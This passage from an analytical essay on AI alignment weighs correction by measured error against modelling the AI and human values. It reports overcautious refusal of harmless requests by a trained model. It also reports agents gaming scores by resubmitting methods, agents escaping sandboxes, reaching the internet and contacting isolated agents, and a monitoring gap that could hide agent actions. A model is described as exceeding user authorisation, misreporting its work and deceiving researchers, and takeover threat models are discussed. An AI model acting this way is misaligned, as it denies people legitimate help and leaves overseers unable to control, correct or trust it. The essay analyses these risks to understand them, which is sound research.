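One hallucination test had a baseline of 0.577, so a score of 0.8 would close 53% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests, which is zero if the score on any test fails to improve. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% give a geometric mean of 40%, compared with 57% for an ordinary average. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

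Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each fault, Chen and colleagues had held back a test of the same kind of failure in a different setting, and the top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten. The selected methods also did better on almost every fault in Petri, a tool in which one AI holds adversarial conversations with a model and another judges its behaviour. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

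This is good evidence that correction by measured error can work, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on the measurement. When the agents received scores from only one test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

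### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline came from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea to write down a training method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, according to Anthropic, while the agents' best method closed 82%.

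However, the researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their ideas. In Millidge's terms, they could only aim once at launch, while the agents could steer. The agents also had an advantage because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and some of those scores were lucky. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. We can learn more from it about the value of feedback than about whether AIs or people are better at alignment research.

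A second use of the human ideas supports Millidge more directly. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose where to start in 30 others. Both groups ended with similar scores, so here, too, feedback made the starting point fairly unimportant.

They also tried having a weaker model correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap on Petri, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 to Opus 4.8's 158 on a general capability index, so we can't infer from this result what happens when the difference in capability is large.

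### What the agents already knew

The agents had much more information than the evaluator's feedback, which contained only scores and a verdict on capability. The loop looks model-free if that feedback is considered alone. Their briefing included a definition of the fault, the names of the tests, the model's starting score on each, and a hint about what would improve it. Four other AI agents had also surveyed the research literature for them, including why each fault arises and which training settings had worked before. That survey is a written plant model. In runs on sycophancy without internet access, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive.

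The agent that developed the winning method for deception used such knowledge. Before training, it wrote that teaching a model to ignore pressure in a question might also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. It therefore built pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, to teach the model to respond to the statement's truth. The agent may have learned about this risk partly from earlier failures, but it was still doing what a plant model is used for, forecasting how training would affect behaviour elsewhere.

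The agents had a reference model too. People decided what counts as deception when they built the tests, and Claude already understood the term. The rules stopped the agents from copying their own good behaviour into the target, so 74% of the methods used the target model's own outputs. For example, the deception method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. Part of the reference was therefore already in the plant, as the integrators were in Boyd's example of the mass. This works for a fault that appears only in some contexts, but it would not supply a value that the model never shows.

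More feedback also couldn't make up for a poor choice of actuator. On sycophancy, agents free to use any training method closed 26.4% of the gap. When Chen and colleagues allowed only training by imitation of example answers, the agents closed 4.5%, even though they could write any data they liked and tried more methods than in any other run.

So the correction in the experiment still depended on models. But the result suggests that developers may not have to supply them, because capable agents already have much of the necessary knowledge. For someone deciding how to spend a research budget, that is nearly as good as correction without models. It does mean relying on the agents' understanding, which nobody has checked separately.

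*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such reliance is dangerous because automated research might produce a convincing result with a critical error that neither people nor AIs notice, leaving developers confident in a misaligned system. Chen and colleagues answer that their study used tests chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, to decide whether a fix had worked. This protects only against errors that the tests can detect.

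For example, in a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest safety score was 48.02, but Chen and colleagues rejected that version because it had started refusing harmless requests. The best version they accepted scored 21.61. They caught the problem because they had foreseen that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe and had added a check for it, and that foresight was a small model of the AI. The agents also gamed the measurement in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

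### Stopping when an error appears

Developers can also respond to an error by stopping. Stopping takes less knowledge than correcting the error, because they don't have to predict what further training will do.

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It was the second such pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. The first followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

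The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of testing its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

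This resembles the pause that Millidge proposed, and it shows that a leading developer can stop, test and repair even under commercial pressure. But the reported repairs were to the AI's surroundings. They made escape harder but did not necessarily make a model less inclined to try. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that a measured error is enough to correct an AI's behaviour.

The sensors had faults as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A developer that relies on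 detected errors to decide when to stop will not stop for errors its monitors miss.

OpenAI found the error in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, before the public had access. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had got worse in two respects and wasn't ready. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), these were staying within what users had authorised and how it reported its work to them. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

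To make this decision, OpenAI needed tests that detected the two faults and a standard that the model failed to meet, but not a complete model of human values or an explanation of why training had gone wrong. In the GPT-4o episode, by contrast, none of the tests that could block the release measured sycophancy.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said that the slides, documents and spreadsheets it produces follow users' directions more closely. That is different from staying within authorisation when acting alone. If further training removed the two faults, this would be a case of correction by measured error, but the release alone doesn't establish that.

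## What the disagreement turns on: moving targets, influenced targets and irreversible mistakes

In the August 2026 trial, AI agents trained faults out of small models. Correcting by measured error was easier there because the tests stayed the same, the models had no influence on what the testers wanted, and the agents could discard any attempt that went wrong. These conditions may fail for an AI that millions of people use for years. The amount of modelling that correction requires depends largely on how badly each condition fails.

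### How fast the target moves

A moving target is a problem only if it moves far between corrections. Suppose that what people want drifts by v a year, that developers measure it again every T years, and that each revision takes d years to reach the AI. Just before a revision arrives, the AI is out of date by about

v(T + d).

If people can tolerate an error of that size, a set point that stays constant between periodic revisions is enough, and nobody needs a model of how wants change. The error is the lag behind a ramp from the worked example, here in a loop that corrects at intervals.

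The size of v depends on what is moving. People's values may change, the same values may imply something new when circumstances change, or people may report unchanged values differently from one day to the next.

The best evidence on values themselves comes from surveys that question the same people for many years. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) asked 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020 how important they found nine values, such as security, power and benevolence. For each value, they correlated people's scores in one year with their scores in another. A correlation of 1 would mean that people had stayed in the same order, from who cared most about the value to who cared least. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve.

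The first figure seems to suggest that values change a great deal in a year. But if they had kept changing at that rate, the correlation after twelve years would have been almost zero. Most of the first year's shortfall must therefore be noise, such as passing moods or the limits of a questionnaire. A simple model separates the two. Let the true correlation shrink by a factor s each year, and let noise multiply every correlation by r. Then

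r·s = 0.532 and r·s¹² = 0.441,

which gives s ≈ 0.983 and r ≈ 0.54. On this estimate the underlying order changes by less than 2% a year, and after twelve years it still has a correlation of about 0.81 with the original order. The model also predicts a correlation of 0.51 for surveys three years apart, close to the 0.525 that Leijen and colleagues found.

These correlations would miss a change that everyone shared. Average values did shift, mainly among Millennials, who came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security and self-direction. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years, and found that values keep changing until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, these Dutch and German studies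 are the only two that take a true lifespan approach to adult values. So the long-term evidence comes from two neighbouring rich countries, and all of it predates the wide use of AI assistants.

Developers can correct an AI much faster than abstract values change. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. If only abstract values changed, revising the target once a year would leave a small error, which favours the view that a measured error is enough.

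What those values imply can change much faster, because each new capability creates cases that nobody has judged. One recent capability, memory, lets an assistant use what it knows about a person from earlier conversations. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair used memories of them. When the instructions were to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42%. When the instructions encouraged as much personalisation as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

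Even when given the memories, existing reward models predicted people's clear preferences only 59% of the time on average, close to the score for always guessing the more common choice. A model that learned from the participants' own judgements reached 73%.

The reward models failed on a question that a new feature had raised, although nobody's values had changed. People who want a model of values would expect this from a record of past verdicts. But fewer than 300 clear judgements about the new feature were enough to get much better results, as people who rely on measured error would expect. The choice between the two views depends on how many such features appear between revisions and how much harm the AI does before the new judgements come in.

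People's reports of their preferences change fastest of all. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. On controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. When nearly everyone agreed about a case, people in the larger of two experiments did so only about 1% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar rates of change, 6–20%, among 404 people. Preferences about AI answers may be less stable still. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were more consistent where they had first called one answer "much better" (74%) than where they had called it "slightly better"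 (59%).

Some of these changes are worth following. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that people frequently revised their ratings of AI answers after acting on them, especially for accuracy and relevance. By then they knew whether the advice was good. Other changes are noise, and choices alone may not show which is which. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to use fewer facts about the patients. Someone who stops counting a patient's past drinking may have decided that doing so is unfair, or may just be tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second.

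A loop that responded fully to every report would mostly be reacting to noise. With the estimates from the Dutch data, a Kalman filter that tracked one person's values through yearly questionnaires would move its estimate only about a sixth of the way towards each new answer. Such slow updating works for values that change by 2% a year, but it would fall far behind a target that moved quickly. So even someone who wants to rely on measured error needs a rough model of how reports vary.

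A fast-moving target would also strengthen the case for a model of the AI, because developers who have to make large, quick corrections need to know more about what each one will do. Similarly, the designer in the worked example had to know b more precisely before raising the gain.

A longer version of Keswani and colleagues' study would help settle how fast the target moves. They repeated some cases within each session, which measures noise, and between sessions, which measures change. Asking the same people about AI behaviour this way for several years, with new questions whenever assistants gain new abilities, would show separately how fast values, their implications and reports change. Developers could compare those speeds with the time they take to revise a model.

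### Targets that the AI moves

The internal model principle assumes that the exosystem runs on its own, as ẇ = s(w). If the AI's behaviour changes what people want, the equation becomes ẇ = s(w, x), where x is the state of the AI. The reference then depends partly on the plant, and the theorem no longer applies. The practical problem is that the error can vanish because the AI has changed what people want to fit what it already does.

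Suppose that there is a gap of 10 between what people want, r, and what the AI does, y. The AI never changes, but people get used to it, and at each step their wants drift 10% of the way towards its behaviour:

r(t+1) = r(t) + 0.1(y − r(t)).

After 20 steps the gap is 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2. An evaluator who measured only the gap would report that the AI was now nearly aligned, although only the people had moved.

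The effect is harder to notice when developers are also correcting the AI. If developers move the AI 10% of the way towards what people want at each step, and people move 10% of the way towards the AI, the gap shrinks by 20% a step and is about 0.1 after 20 steps. The training looks excellent even though people have covered half the distance. In general, if people cover a share a of the gap at each step and the AI covers a share c, people cover a/(a + c) of the original distance. A larger a also closes the gap faster, so correction looks more successful when the AI influences people more easily.

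It is less clear how much AI systems influence people's values in practice. McKinlay and colleagues list damage to human values among the main risks the field discusses. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured the effect of a single conversation by asking 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any values.

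Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to their own interests, such as success, and less to their relations with others. The shift was 0.31–0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI. So an AI can influence people's priorities without trying to persuade them, but the effect of a single conversation is brief. We don't know from this experiment whether the effects of daily conversations would add up. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. According to Rahman and colleagues, Teng and colleagues found that five-minute chats with a bot designed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks.

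People may also come to prefer AI itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. But they made that choice immediately afterwards, so recency may explain some of the effect.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. Russell and Dragan, who co-wrote it, had helped devise the assistance game in which preferences never change. In the new model, θ is a person's present state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. Each θ has its own way of scoring what the AI does, so someone has to decide which θ's scoring to use.

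In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure at +100. If each exposure counts at the score Bob gives it at the time, the total is positive from the third exposure on, so an AI that plans that far ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems work much like this when they maximise clicks over time.

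Using only Bob's initial preferences for scoring protects him if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the AI will keep him a believer and convert him back if he begins to doubt. Periodically revising the target works when it drifts slowly, but may not help here, because when developers ask Bob again what he wants, he is still a believer and says he wants more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a weakness in each.

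| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | What they wanted before the AI influenced them counts for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI can lock people into their early preferences |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
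| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often the AI can do nothing |
| The person's right now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of preferences that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's conduct no worse than inaction | Often the AI can do nothing |

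They also show why better mathematics may not solve this. The same numbers as in Bob's example can describe a case where the influence looks welcome, such as a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. The formal model is the same for the piano teacher and the conspiracy theorist because it doesn't represent which changes to a person are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of legitimate change.

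Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same model but aim to govern how people's preferences change over time. They expect AI to influence people whatever developers do, so they propose limits on the influence. An AI shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their long-term commitments, or make them more mistaken about facts that affect what they want. People should endorse how their preferences changed when they look back. When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

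Another limit applies directly to the drifting gap. Kanwal and Tran cap the distance, at every step, between people's expected preferences under the AI and those under some baseline. They also cap the sum of these distances over time. Suppose people's wants would have stayed the same without the AI, and the cap on the distance is 2. Then the gap can't fall below 8 unless the AI itself changes, so most of the error stays visible.

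But someone has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone with an addiction, because recovery would then count as a distortion. A person's later endorsement can't settle the matter either, since Bob the believer endorses what happened to him. Kanwal and Tran concede that alignment remains underdetermined until somebody decides which changes count as improvements. This difficulty is more explicit in their approach than in a reward score, but like Carroll and colleagues' rules, their approach needs a standard for improvement that it doesn't supply.

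If people's wants are largely independent of AI, developers can take a measured error at face value. If AI strongly influences what people want, developers need some standard besides what people currently say, which favours a model of values. That model can't just be a frozen copy of earlier preferences, because that could lock people into them. The case for a plant model also gets stronger, because people are now part of the plant, and developers need to know how the AI changes its users as well as how training changes the AI.

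To measure the influence, researchers could randomly assign people to different assistants, or to none, for many months and measure everyone's values well after the trial had ended. Developers can run a cheaper check now by keeping an old version of the AI and asking people to rate its answers again each year. If the ratings rise although the answers are the same, the raters have changed. Neither method can show whether the change was legitimate.

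### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Learning by trial how a plant responds works only if the learner can recover from its mistakes, and Nussbaum's controller could not do so once its input was limited. The view that a measured error is enough therefore depends on early mistakes being small enough to correct.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people must get the alignment of advanced AI right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time that an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. When a weaker AI misbehaves, people are still there to correct it, so developers can learn from its failures. But they then have to apply what they have learned to a system that, unlike the weaker ones, could win a conflict with them. If their methods don't carry over, nobody gets a second attempt. His point was that people normally solve hard technical problems by failing at them first,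 not that alignment is impossible in principle.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but replied that people can learn a great deal from earlier experiments and failures. This reply is strongest if capability rises in small steps, because each system then closely resembles the last, and developers can correct its faults while it is still too weak to do lasting damage. Millidge's proposal to pause and test after every round of self-improvement relies on the same idea.

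Small steps are useful only if developers find the faults between steps. In the example of the unstable plant with a limited input, the controller can correct only errors below 15. Ten errors of 2 do no harm if the controller corrects each one before the next arrives. But an error of 2 that the sensor misses grows by 20% each time step and passes 15 after 12 time steps.

Smaller steps also have to be much safer than large ones, because there are more of them. If one large step has a 10% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, ten small steps with a 1% chance each have a total risk of 9.6%, which is hardly better. If the chance falls to 0.1% per step, the total is about 1%. So the reply to Yudkowsky works only if the risk of a step falls faster than its size. That is plausible if most faults show up early in a mild form, but not if the dangerous fault is an AI that behaves well until it is strong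 enough to resist correction.

The evidence so far mildly favours the reply. AIs have misbehaved while people could still stop them, and developers have responded by restoring an older model or pausing training. In the trial of AI agents, methods found on small models also worked on larger ones. These cases are evidence against the idea that all faults stay hidden until it is too late. However, they all come from below the threshold Yudkowsky describes, and any fault that stayed hidden would be missing from the record.

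Many mistakes fall between correctable and fatal, but the argument treats them all as one or the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that people must be able to change those goals later. By this definition, people can lose some control to AIs far below superintelligence, even if no AI gains control. Bob loses some control in this way if his assistant keeps him from ever changing his mind. Restoring an older model can also leave some of the damage in place. Withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, as OpenAI did, could not undo the decisions people had made on its advice.

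Some losses may happen without any critical attempt. Chin and colleagues discuss work by Kulveit and colleagues on how the economy, culture and states could each stop serving human preferences as AI gradually takes over more of what people do. Each step might be small and easy to reverse, yet people could become too dependent on the result to go back. This is a problem for the stepwise reply, because small steps are safe only if people correct errors as they go. It is equally a problem for anyone who prepares only for one decisive moment.

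Developers can learn what they need from measured errors as long as mistakes remain correctable. If some mistakes are permanent, developers must predict the effect of a correction before they rely on it, which requires a model of the AI. They also need a model of values good enough to recognise a bad outcome in advance, because they can't wait for people to object.

Nobody can safely test what happens beyond the threshold, but developers could test how well their knowledge carries over from one model to the next before they reach it. Before training each more capable model, they could record which faults they expect and how well they expect existing corrections to work, then publish the results. A long run of accurate forecasts would support the stepwise reply, while frequent surprises would suggest that people can't learn enough from one system about the next. Even a good record would leave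 some doubt about the first AI that could successfully resist correction, because none of the earlier forecasts would have been about such a system.
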